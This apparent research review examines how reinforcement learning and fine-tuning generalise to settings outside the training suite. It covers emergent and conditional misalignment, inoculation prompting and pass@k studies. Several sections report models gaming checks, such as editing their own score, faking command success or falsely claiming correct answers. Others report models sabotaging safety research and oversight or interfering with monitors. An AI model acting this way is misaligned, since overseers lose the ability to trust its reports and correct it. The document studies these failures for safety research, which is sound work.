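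One version was fine-tuned on a random mix of the two strategies, so it often chose the wrong one and solved about 80 percent of problems. Reinforcement learning on longer problems then raised its success rate to at least 95 percent on both kinds of problem, mainly because it learned to match the strategy to the problem. Versions fine-tuned on only one strategy levelled off at about 60 percent (forwards) and 50 percent (backwards), with essentially no improvement on the kind that did not suit their strategy.

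A real model's weights can therefore depend on the prompt, at least for kinds of problem in the suite. This makes a broader suite more useful than it would be if the weights were fixed. If Barzdukas and colleagues had trained their first model on both labels, it could have learned to be Alice under A and Bob under B. But training on A alone did not select for that distinction, and the model became Alice under both.

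The strategies themselves also improved with practice, though this contributed less than choosing between them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies appear. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), however, reinforcement learning assembled higher-level strategies from short chains of steps that the model had learned in pretraining. Training that builds new policies could produce behaviour outside the suite that would not appear in any inventory of the starting model.

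Other evidence supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly selects among approaches a model already has. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) explains that a trained model beats its untrained version when each gets a few attempts at a problem, but the untrained version often catches up when both get many. In those cases, the untrained version could already find a successful approach, but rarely did.

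Training can select too strongly for one strategy. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained models from the Qwen and Phi families on problems with checkable answers, using five common training methods. Accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. They found that the models had come to rely on a single strategy, and that prompts for other strategies no longer worked well. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent this. To fix it, they prompted the model with several strategies during training and stopped any one of them from improving much faster than the rest. This raised scores by up to 13.4 percentage points over the training methods they compared it with.

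These studies concern ways of solving problems. Training on one task may also select a character that affects how the model behaves on other tasks, though the evidence for this comes mostly from supervised fine-tuning. In one case of emergent misalignment, a model trained to write insecure code expressed a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a change in the character the model is playing, since someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious. If the prompts explicitly request insecure code, training on the same code no longer has this broad effect. The behaviour is almost the same in both cases, but an obedient assistant would also write insecure code when asked, so training with those prompts does not favour a malicious character over a helpful one.

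### Looking for selection in an ordinary model

To show that policy selection explains a failure outside the suite, researchers would first need a way to recognise the policies. An ordinary model's responses don't include a policy's name, but they may contain some other marker. For example, the email assistant might begin some responses by noting who its actions could affect and begin others by working out how to win the contract. Before reinforcement learning, researchers could sample many responses, both on the suite and in the inbox, and record how often each opening occurs and what the assistant does next.

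They would repeat the measurement after training. Let g_i be the rate of good conduct in the inbox after opening i, and w_i the share of inbox responses with that opening, with a prime marking the values after training. The total change in good conduct then has two parts:

$g' - g = \sum_i (w'_i - w_i)\, g_i + \sum_i w'_i\,(g'_i - g_i)$

The first sum is the effect of choosing different policies, and the second is the effect of changes within them. In the experiment with English and Chinese reasoning, the first sum accounted for nearly all of the change. If the same were true of the inbox, and the openings had shifted in the same direction on the suite, that would be good evidence of selection.

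A marker might still be a side effect of whatever causes the behaviour. Researchers could test this by writing the opening themselves and letting the model continue. If a trained model returns to its earlier good behaviour when given the opening that training made rare, the discarded policy is still there and the opening helps to trigger it. If it does not return to that behaviour, the result is harder to interpret, since the findings of Huang and colleagues suggest that long training can make a discarded strategy inaccessible.

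To test the effect of starting weights, Geodesic proposes teaching a model a harmless habit that doesn't affect its reward, such as calling software bugs goblins, and then training it on coding tasks. Researchers could make one copy with the habit in 40 percent of its responses and another with it in 60 percent. If the habit grows in both copies, training probably favours it for some hidden reason. If it shrinks in the 40 percent copy and grows in the 60 percent copy, training is amplifying the starting mix. If both copies stay where they started, training is preserving the mix. Each copy would need many runs, because chance in the first few updates could determine whether the habit grows or shrinks in a single run.

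Geodesic also suggests a version in which the habit appears on tasks outside the suite. For a closer match to the inbox, the fine-tuning examples could pair one style of coding with careful handling of email and another, equally successful style with careless handling. Reinforcement learning would then use only the coding tasks. If the model's handling of email changed in line with the winning coding style, and the change reversed when the researchers reversed the pairing, it would be difficult to explain by anything other than the pairing.

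## Bad behaviour that corrective training does not reach

Training sometimes teaches a model to behave badly. Faulty tests may reward a coding model for cheating, or a fine-tuning dataset may contain harmful examples that nobody noticed. Developers also train models to behave well, usually in chat, and this may remove the bad behaviour there but not elsewhere. The model then has a conditional policy, like Alice or Bob, except that nobody built it on purpose. The bad behaviour comes from later training rather than from a pretrained default, and the corrective tasks don't cover all the settings where it occurs.

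### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) exclude mistakes caused by a loss of ability, and warn that measured rates depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers, and the score below which an answer counts as bad.

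In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair. They traced it partly to a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that is strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models.

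The damage also seemed easy to undo. After 35 training updates on secure code, each using four examples, the insecure-code model's rate of bad answers fell from 17.7 to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. But the test used ordinary questions that did not resemble the harmful coding examples.

### Three ways to combine harmful and harmless data

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether such corrections hold when a question does resemble the harmful data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times per question. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and the researchers counted scores below 30 as misaligned.

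In one experiment, models were trained on recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other dish was safe. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no bad answers to ordinary questions. When the questions mentioned the sea, it gave bad answers 8.7 percent of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip and 4.3 percent of the time to one who wanted quick money in the maritime industry. The researchers excluded answers that were recipes, so the bad behaviour had spread beyond cooking, but it still depended on the marine setting. It was less confined to that setting in GPT-4.1, which gave some bad answers to ordinary questions even when 10 percent of the recipes were poisoned.

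Another experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary chats in which the assistant was helpful. To make the test resemble the code, the researchers added a system prompt telling the model to put its answer inside a Python string. This instruction is harmless, and the original GPT-4o gave no bad answers with it.

In the last of the three, the model was trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful chats, as might happen if a developer discovered the problem late.

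| Training data | Model | Bad answers, ordinary questions | Bad answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% chats | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chats | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chats | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chats | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chats | GPT-4o | Near 0 | 0.41% |

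In the mixtures, a small amount of harmless data made the model look safe on ordinary questions, but it still gave some bad answers in the Python format even when only 5 percent of the data was insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, including when the harmful data was bad security advice and the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

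Training on the chats afterwards worked much better, possibly because a mixture keeps teaching the bad behaviour until the end of training. The remaining rate of 0.41 percent was low, though about ten times the rate on ordinary questions, and most of the correction had carried over to the Python format.

The amount of harmful data also did not reliably predict the answers to individual questions. On average across all the questions, more insecure code meant more bad answers in the Python format. But when the user offered to grant the model one wish, GPT-4o's rate of bad answers peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell at higher shares.

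### Why a chat test overstates the correction

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on harmful data makes a model more likely to misbehave in general and also ties misbehaviour to cues in the data, such as a code template. Further training on harmless chats reduces the general tendency but has less effect on the misbehaviour tied to cues, because the chats don't contain those cues.

The earlier example with shared weights shows how a correction can transfer and still fall short. Suppose chat and coding have an overlap of 0.5, so half of any change in the log-odds of good conduct in one carries over to the other. The model starts with an even chance of good conduct in both, which is a log-odds of 0. Training on harmful coding examples lowers the coding log-odds to −4 and the chat log-odds to −2. The developer then trains on chat until the chat log-odds rise by 6, to 4. This raises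 the coding log-odds by 3, to −1.

| Stage | Good conduct in chat | Good conduct in coding |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| After harmful coding examples | 12% | 2% |
| After correction in chat | 98% | 27% |

With an overlap of 0.9, the same procedure would leave good conduct in coding at 94 percent. But the chat score would be 98 percent in either case, because the developer trained until it reached that level. Testing the model on new chats would show that it had not just memorised the training chats, but would not measure its conduct in coding.

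The effect on users depends on how often their prompts resemble the harmful data. If a share p of prompts do, the overall rate of bad answers is

$(1-p)\,a + p\,b$

where a is the rate on ordinary prompts and b is the rate on prompts that resemble the harmful data. A chat test measures only a. For GPT-4o trained on 20 percent insecure code, a is at most 0.4 percent and b is 22.3 percent. If a tenth of prompts resembled the code, the overall rate would be about 2.6 percent, more than six times what the chat test shows. In real use both rates would probably be lower, since the researchers chose questions that tend to bring out bad answers.

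A developer could add code-like prompts to the test, but would first have to suspect the code. Dubiński and colleagues think that a developer who doesn't know which training data was harmful is unlikely to guess the right cues. If the developer did know, they could remove the data instead.

### Making the bad behaviour expected

Inoculation prompting is another way to limit the damage. During training, the developer adds an instruction that makes the bad behaviour expected, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The developer hopes the model will learn to misbehave only when told to.

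Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This reduced bad answers to ordinary questions, but they returned under other system prompts, at rates of up to 31 percent. Some of these prompts were harmless, such as one describing the model as "maximally truth-seeking". The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

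Even a prompt that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt can bring the behaviour back. In another test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the trained models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With the inoculation prompt, they nearly always did, and they often did even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied greatly between training runs. A differently worded inoculation prompt produced models that responded only to close paraphrases of it.

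Training on the model's own responses sometimes helped. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models to give false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for false answers. They then asked the models the eight open questions with the same prompt.

| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
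| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

The inoculation prompt for GPT-4.1 was shorter than the one for the other two models. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, lowering its rate to 3.1 percent even when the answers came from another model, but it did not help Qwen3-32B. In a version where users asked for insecure code for teaching, training GPT-4.1 on its own code removed the effect completely.

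Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, often with written reasoning, so it might leave less conditional misalignment than these fine-tuning experiments suggest. Dubiński and colleagues did not test this.

### Exploits learned by reinforcement learning

In a 2025 experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models that learned to cheat at coding and later sabotaged safety research. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts then eliminated misconduct on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the misconduct on some agentic tests remained. Inoculation prompting reduced misconduct beyond the cheating itself by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude.

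*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes four "vulnerability games", training tasks that each contain a loophole. In one, harmful and harmless prompts came in different writing styles. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, an account of the same work, explains that models learned to respond safely to prompts in the style typical of a test and unsafely to prompts in other styles. Reinforcement learning produced this conditional policy without a researcher writing out the two policies first.

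In another game, models answered questions and reported whether their own answers were correct. Audits were rare, so the models learned to claim success every time. A third game scored summaries by how many words and phrases they shared with a reference text, which rewarded copying. In the last game, models submitted code in a file that also contained their score, and they learned to change the score.

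IBM Research describes these exploits as general skills that apply broadly to new tasks, but according to the paper's abstract, they transferred "in structured but limited ways". They also spread to models that learned by imitating a cheating model. In several cases, an exploit lasted longer in a model that learned it through reinforcement learning than in one that copied it through supervised fine-tuning. So training a model on its own attempts, as reinforcement learning does, may make a bad habit harder to remove, even though it may also limit how far the habit spreads.

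Performance on the intended task sometimes stayed the same or improved while cheating increased. A developer who tracked only that performance would see no reason to begin corrective training.

### Cheating that stayed narrow

Learning to cheat does not always lead to wider misconduct. In 2026, researchers used reinforcement learning alone to train two open models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, on varied coding tasks with loopholes, without telling the models that the loopholes existed. Both models learned to cheat, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. In one environment, it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success.

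Both models also cheated more on new tasks, especially coding tasks and those where the scoring was easy to work out. But on six tests of wider misconduct, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious people, their scores stayed close to zero, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes interfered with a monitoring system, as it had before the training. The researchers then tried to provoke wider misconduct by adding a prompt that called cheating a sign of a broken, misaligned model. Cheating soon returned to its previous level, but wider misconduct still did not appear.

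OpenAI similarly found no sign of a malicious character during part of the reinforcement learning for its o3 model. This is weaker evidence because successful cheating remained very rare in that training, so there was little bad behaviour to spread.

In an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, a version of OpenAI's o3-mini learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on about 80 percent of coding tasks. It gave no malicious answers to the usual questions, but it sabotaged oversight in 32.8 percent of test scenarios, for example by removing safety checks to make a system faster. When a question required tools it did not have, it answered confidently 27.1 percent of the time. The rates for a version trained with a stricter grader were 10.4 percent and 17.3 percent.

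| Experiment | How the model learned about the exploits | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models, MacDiarmid and colleagues | From documents or prompts that described them | Strong on many tests |
| Olmo 3 and gpt-oss, a repetition with open models | From documents or prompts that described them | Inconsistent, mostly on one or two tests |
| o3-mini, Wang and colleagues | By trial and error | None on the usual questions, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
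| Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b | By trial and error | Almost none |

### What the disagreement may turn on

Reinforcement learning does not prevent emergent misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini with a grader that rewarded bad advice, the model began to give malicious answers on other subjects too. The effect was considerably stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. In their supervised fine-tuning experiments with GPT-4o, earlier safety training made no such difference.

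This suggests that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, which could explain the results for Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Both became misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on examples of bad behaviour, even though their developers had already trained them for good conduct. Supervised fine-tuning can impose malicious responses on a model, but a well-behaved model learning from its own attempts might find many ways to cheat at coding without ever producing a malicious thought to reinforce.

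Telling the model about the exploits beforehand may also contribute. In the replication with open models, training on documents about reward hacking increased misconduct in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. The documents might link cheating to a broader idea of a badly behaved AI. They cannot be the whole explanation, because some misconduct also appeared in models that learned about the exploits only from their prompts.

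Whether malice spreads probably also depends on the kind of bad behaviour. Bad medical advice harms the person who asked for it, while cheating on a coding test has no obvious victim. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that the more strongly a model's pretraining text associates a behaviour with malice, the harder it is to stop the malice from spreading. Contrary to what a developer would expect, training on more varied tricks may reduce the spread, because the model might learn only the tricks, whereas practising the same few might teach it to be a cheater. But this explanation is a guess made after the results were known, and Anthropic's own training tasks were probably varied as well.

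Some of the disagreement may come from the tests. The o3-mini that cheated would have looked harmless if tested only on the usual questions. In the replication with open models, the average rate of misconduct never exceeded 15 percent, but one model framed a colleague in 71 percent of the runs that gave it the chance. Averages can hide such differences, so Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, using 3,202 prompts. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate could behave badly in different ways.

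The wording of a test can also determine whether a habit appears. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that after fine-tuning on one set of exploits, gpt-oss models used unfamiliar exploits more often whether or not anyone asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked. For Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, it would be informative to put the ordinary questions into prompts that look like the coding tasks, as Dubiński and colleagues did with the Python format.

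If those two models cheat only on tasks where they can gain a score, their cheating is less dangerous than general malice. It would also be harder to correct by training on chats, because the reward model would have nothing to penalise if the model behaved well in every chat.

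## Skills the suite does not exercise

Coverage gaps can limit a model's abilities as well as its behaviour. Suppose the email assistant was trained on thousands of programming tasks and web searches, and a business asks it to agree a delivery date with four suppliers over a week of messages. If it does this badly, it may never have acquired the skill, in pretraining or afterwards. It may have the skill but use it in only a few attempts out of a hundred. Or it may have had the skill before reinforcement learning and lost it while training on other tasks.

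A skill the model lacks takes a lot of practice to build, but one it has and rarely shows may need only a short run of reinforcement learning on the tasks the suite left out. If training has eroded a skill, the developer can return to an earlier version of the model or put some of the old tasks back into the suite.

### One attempt and many attempts

The average score on single attempts cannot tell these cases apart. Researchers therefore also use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

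$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1 percent, a pass@64 of 47 percent and a pass@256 of 92 percent. Pass@k stays at zero for a model that cannot do the task at all.

Two models with the same average can score very differently on this measure. Suppose one always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem on a quarter of its attempts. Both average 25 percent, but with 16 attempts per problem, the first still solves 25 percent of the problems and the second solves 99 percent.

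To find out whether training has worn a skill away, a tester also needs the model from before reinforcement learning.

| Missing skill | Many attempts, before training | One attempt, after training | Many attempts, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never acquired | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Present but rarely expressed | Usually succeeds | Usually fails | Usually succeeds |
| Worn away | Usually succeeds | Fails | Fails |

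Sixty-four failures in a row rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a success rate above about 4.6 percent, so "never acquired" means "too rare for the test to detect". Guessing can make a missing skill look present, since random answers to a question with four options have a pass@16 of 99 percent. A skill can also look worn away when training has only suppressed it. For example, the model that always became Alice would fail every attempt under label B, even though it still had the knowledge needed to answer. Brief retraining is therefore a useful further check.

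Length limits can also hide a skill that a model already has. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On problems where training had helped under a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the original models scored 44 percent at that limit and the trained ones scored 68 percent. The original models scored 80 percent when they could write up to 64,000 tokens, which suggests they had mostly failed before because they ran out of tokens.

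### Agents in five environments

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in one environment at a time and tested them in five. In WebShop, the agent buys products from a simulated shop, and in SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it makes items in a text version of Minecraft. In ALFWorld, it does household chores in rooms described in words, and in BabyAI, it follows instructions in a grid world.

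Within an environment, skills learned on easy tasks carried over well to hard ones. The researchers sorted tasks into easy and hard by how often the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded before training. Training that model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The gain on hard SearchQA questions was smaller, from 10.4 to 21.1.

Across environments, the gains were much smaller. The table gives the larger model's scores, averaged over eight attempts per task.

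| Training environment | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 |

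On average, the larger model gained about 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3.44 in the others, while the smaller model gained about 51 and 3.32.

Some of the transfer makes sense. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.48 points, and both environments depend on searching. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained agent searched for the important details.

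Training on BabyAI had the opposite effect, cutting the larger model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list. But the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36, so this can't be the whole explanation. The scores are also averages over attempts, so they don't show whether the larger model had lost the skill or just stopped using it.

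Skills seemed to last longer when the agent had practised them directly during reinforcement learning. An agent trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 86.32 on WebShop, compared with 86.5 before the second stage. But after training on TextCraft and then BabyAI, an agent's WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0. Neither stage included shopping, so training never rewarded the agent for keeping that skill.

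### Two household tasks left out of training

A gap can also be much narrower than a whole environment. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B on four of ALFWorld's six kinds of task and tested it on all six. The training tasks did not include cooling an object before putting it away, or putting away two objects.

| Task | Trained on? | Prompting only | Standard reinforcement learning | Meta-RL |
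|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place | Yes | 91.9% | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| Examine in light | Yes | 52.9% | 83.0% | 100.0% |
| Clean and place | Yes | 48.4% | 67.9% | 90.2% |
| Heat and place | Yes | 44.8% | 86.6% | 89.5% |
| Cool and place | No | 42.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% |
| Place two objects | No | 21.2% | 36.0% | 50.2% |

Standard reinforcement learning improved scores on the untrained tasks by about 15 points each, far more than most transfer between environments, but it still left a clear gap between trained and untrained tasks. Before training, the model was about equally good at heating and cooling, which are very similar chores. Training on heating raised its heating score by 41.8 points and its cooling score by only 15.3.

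Meta-RL, the method that did better, gives a model up to three attempts at the same task during training. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection before trying again. Earlier attempts also get credit for a later success, so the model can benefit from using the first one to explore. Both methods used the same number of attempts for each update, but meta-RL took about twice as long to train.

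Some of the meta-RL agent's advantage may depend on having more than one attempt. In Minesweeper, it solved 44.1 percent of boards on the first attempt, while the best standard method solved 52.0 percent. Within three attempts, it solved 74.4 percent, compared with 55.1 percent. In other tasks, such as placing an order with a supplier, an agent may not get a second attempt after a mistake.

### What the model brings from imitation

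The benefit of reinforcement learning also depends on the examples a model imitated beforehand. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work at a command line. It distinguishes skills, such as writing a correct search command or installing a package, from behaviours that extend over several steps, such as checking the result before finishing.

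A language model recorded which of 60 skills each agent used in 589 tasks, before and after reinforcement learning. Skills that were rare before training were generally still rare afterwards. Training had more effect on which tasks the agent used each skill for than on how often it used the skill overall. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents acquire the skills through imitation and pretraining, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches them when to use those skills.

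To test this, they fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B on about 13,600 example sessions each. One set of sessions came mainly from two sources and covered few skills, while the other came from many sources and covered more. The two models scored about the same after fine-tuning, but after identical reinforcement learning, the model trained on the broader set scored much higher. A developer comparing them only before reinforcement learning would have had little reason to prefer either. The sources may also have differed in quality, so the range of skills may not explain the whole difference.

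If an agent has a broad enough start, practice in a few areas can improve its performance in others. In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues limited reinforcement learning to debugging and system administration. The agent's success rate still rose from 45.5 to 57.6 percent on held-out numerical tasks and from 29.2 to 47.7 percent on data tasks.

Varied examples can help even when they teach no additional skills. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) selected two equal-sized sets from one pool of correct solutions, one with varied chains of reasoning and one with similar ones. After the same reinforcement learning, the model that had imitated the varied solutions scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8 in puzzle environments missing from the imitation data. The reinforcement learning did include those environments, so the result concerns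 how well a model learns from practice, not how it handles tasks that neither stage covers.

Their explanation is that imitating varied solutions leaves the model with more problems on which some attempts succeed and others fail, the only kind that gives a training signal. For a group of G attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is

$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$

If a model has a 1 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is about 15 percent. If its chance per attempt is 0.1 percent, that falls to 1.6 percent. In a related test on 64 mathematics problems, before reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied solutions had mixed results on 54.7 percent of problems, compared with 46.9 percent for the other model, even though the model trained on varied solutions had slightly lower average accuracy.

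### Tasks a model half knows

Studies of reinforcement learning often reach conflicting conclusions because their models start with different amounts of relevant skill. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this skill by pass@k before training and called it model-task alignment, a term unrelated to a model's values. They trained models with correct rewards, random rewards, and rewards for whichever answer the model gave most often.

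| Model and test | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Most common answer rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SynLogic puzzles | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so when it improves Qwen's mathematics by 16.7 points, the training must be bringing out something the model could already do. Rewarding the most common answer improved Qwen's mathematics almost as much as rewarding correct answers. On the logic puzzles, where Qwen's answers were nearly always wrong, rewarding the most common answer helped very little, but rewarding correct answers added 41.1 points.

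Wu and colleagues attribute Qwen's gains from random rewards more to existing skill than to memorised test questions. Qwen may have memorised some of the mathematics test, since, given the first 60 percent of a question, it completed the rest word for word 21.2 percent of the time. But random rewards also raised its score from 27.2 to 53.6 on a set of invented arithmetic operations, which showed no sign of such leakage and on which it already had a high pass@k.

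The quality of the reward matters a lot for a task the model rarely gets right, such as the week of negotiations with suppliers. A researcher who studies only familiar mathematics could easily conclude that it hardly matters.

### New abilities or more frequent ones?

The larger dispute is over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mainly leads it to use existing ones more often. The best-known case for the second view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher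 than its trained version at 128 attempts.

Reinforcement learning seemed to narrow what a model could solve. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 steadily fell. Imitating a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised scores at every number of attempts. To check that the original models were not just guessing, Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on 25 of the hardest school mathematics questions the models had answered correctly. For 24 of these, at least one attempt had reached the answer by sound reasoning.

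Yang's comparison of 20 models, from October 2026, is largely consistent with this. Nearly all of the models had practised mathematics and seen almost no physics in reinforcement learning, so physics was close to a coverage gap. Their physics scores rose by an average of 4.6 points, of which 1.7 came from finishing within the length limit and 2.6 from getting finished answers right more often. Problems that the original model had got wrong in all eight attempts added only 0.3 points, after subtracting those that only the original model could solve.

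Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. Just 3.5 percent of them counted as evidence of new physics ability, mostly because the original models solved the others when given more attempts. The main physics set excluded problems that a similar model never solved, which limited how many new successes could appear. But on a harder set without this filter, the net gain from newly solved problems was still at most 1.8 points.

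Reinforcement learning may extend the range of questions an agent can answer with tools. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first find the director's name and then search for that person, and repeated single searches cannot replace this sequence. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave agents 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. The original agent solved 77 and the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. On mathematics, which the training left out, both solved 84.

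The difference of four questions is weaker evidence than the paper's conclusion suggests. The trained agent solved five questions that the original could not and failed one that the original solved. If the agents were equally capable, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22 percent of the time. The evidence that reinforcement learning did better than imitation is stronger. An agent fine-tuned on worked examples for the same training questions solved only 73. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned agent missed, and missed only one that the fine-tuned agent solved. Zhai and colleagues also found that training had mostly shifted the agent towards strategies it already used, especially in how it combined the retrieved information, a finding that both sides could cite as support.

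Training on combined skills may also produce new abilities. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.39 percent on three-part problems after training on problems made by joining two simpler ones, compared with 40.27 percent after training on the original, separate problems. But the combination may need to appear somewhere in training. In *Select and Improve*, reinforcement learning extended a model's chains from two parts to between three and five if the imitation data had included two-part examples. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model had each separate skill. *OMEGA* (2025) also reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately almost always failed to combine them. A suite can therefore include every skill a job requires without training a model to do the job.

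Two further findings help explain the disagreement. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raises pass@128 only when pretraining has not covered the task heavily and the practice problems are just beyond what the model can reliably do. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming tests, which pretraining covers well. The result also depends on how the models are tested. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports a gain of 36 points after reinforcement learning when a judge also checked the reasoning over 192 attempts. The gain shrank to 10 points and was no longer statistically clear when the original model could reason at length before answering, as the trained one did.

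The evidence favours Yue and colleagues on familiar subjects, but it is less settled for unfamiliar tasks and long sequences of actions. Nearly all of it comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

### How rare a skill can be

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new solution. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so strictly speaking no solution is new to it. In practice, the reward can reinforce a successful solution only if the model produces it often enough during training.

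Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured this in a game where a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key fails twice, the hammer is more likely to work. They pretrained small models on games that differed in how often they showed this switch, then trained the models with reinforcement learning.

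Nine out of ten runs with small groups of attempts learned the switch when it appeared in 1 of every 23 such decisions, but none of 90 runs did when it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer. Training made the switch even rarer in those 90 runs, cutting its probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards. But with four or eight times as much training, 15 out of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 rate. A run had about an even chance of learning it when 35 of its groups were expected to include at least one attempt that switched and won.

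The researchers tested nine such pairs of obstacle and tool, and in most runs the model learned to switch tools on all nine or none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned the general rule of trying the other tool after repeated failures. Training can therefore improve a skill in situations where the model never practised it, provided the model practises it successfully elsewhere.

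### What this means for a gap

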